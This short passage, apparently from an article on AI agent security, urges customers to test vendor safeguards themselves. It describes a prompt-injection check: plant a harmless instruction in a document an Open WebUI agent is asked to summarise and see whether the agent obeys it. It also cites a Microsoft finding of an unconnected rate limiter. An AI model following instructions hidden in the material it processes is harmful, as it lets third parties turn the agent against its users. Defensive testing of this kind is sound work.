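A vendor's disclaimer does not excuse leaving a safeguard untested. Customers can do some of the testing themselves. A company using Open WebUI could plant a harmless instruction in a document, ask its agent to summarise the document, and see whether the agent follows the instruction and whether a permission check stops it. In the April 2026 assessment, Microsoft found that one of its toolkit's rate limiters was not connected to anything. A customer relying on it could have discovered this in a few minutes by sending more requests than the limit allowed.
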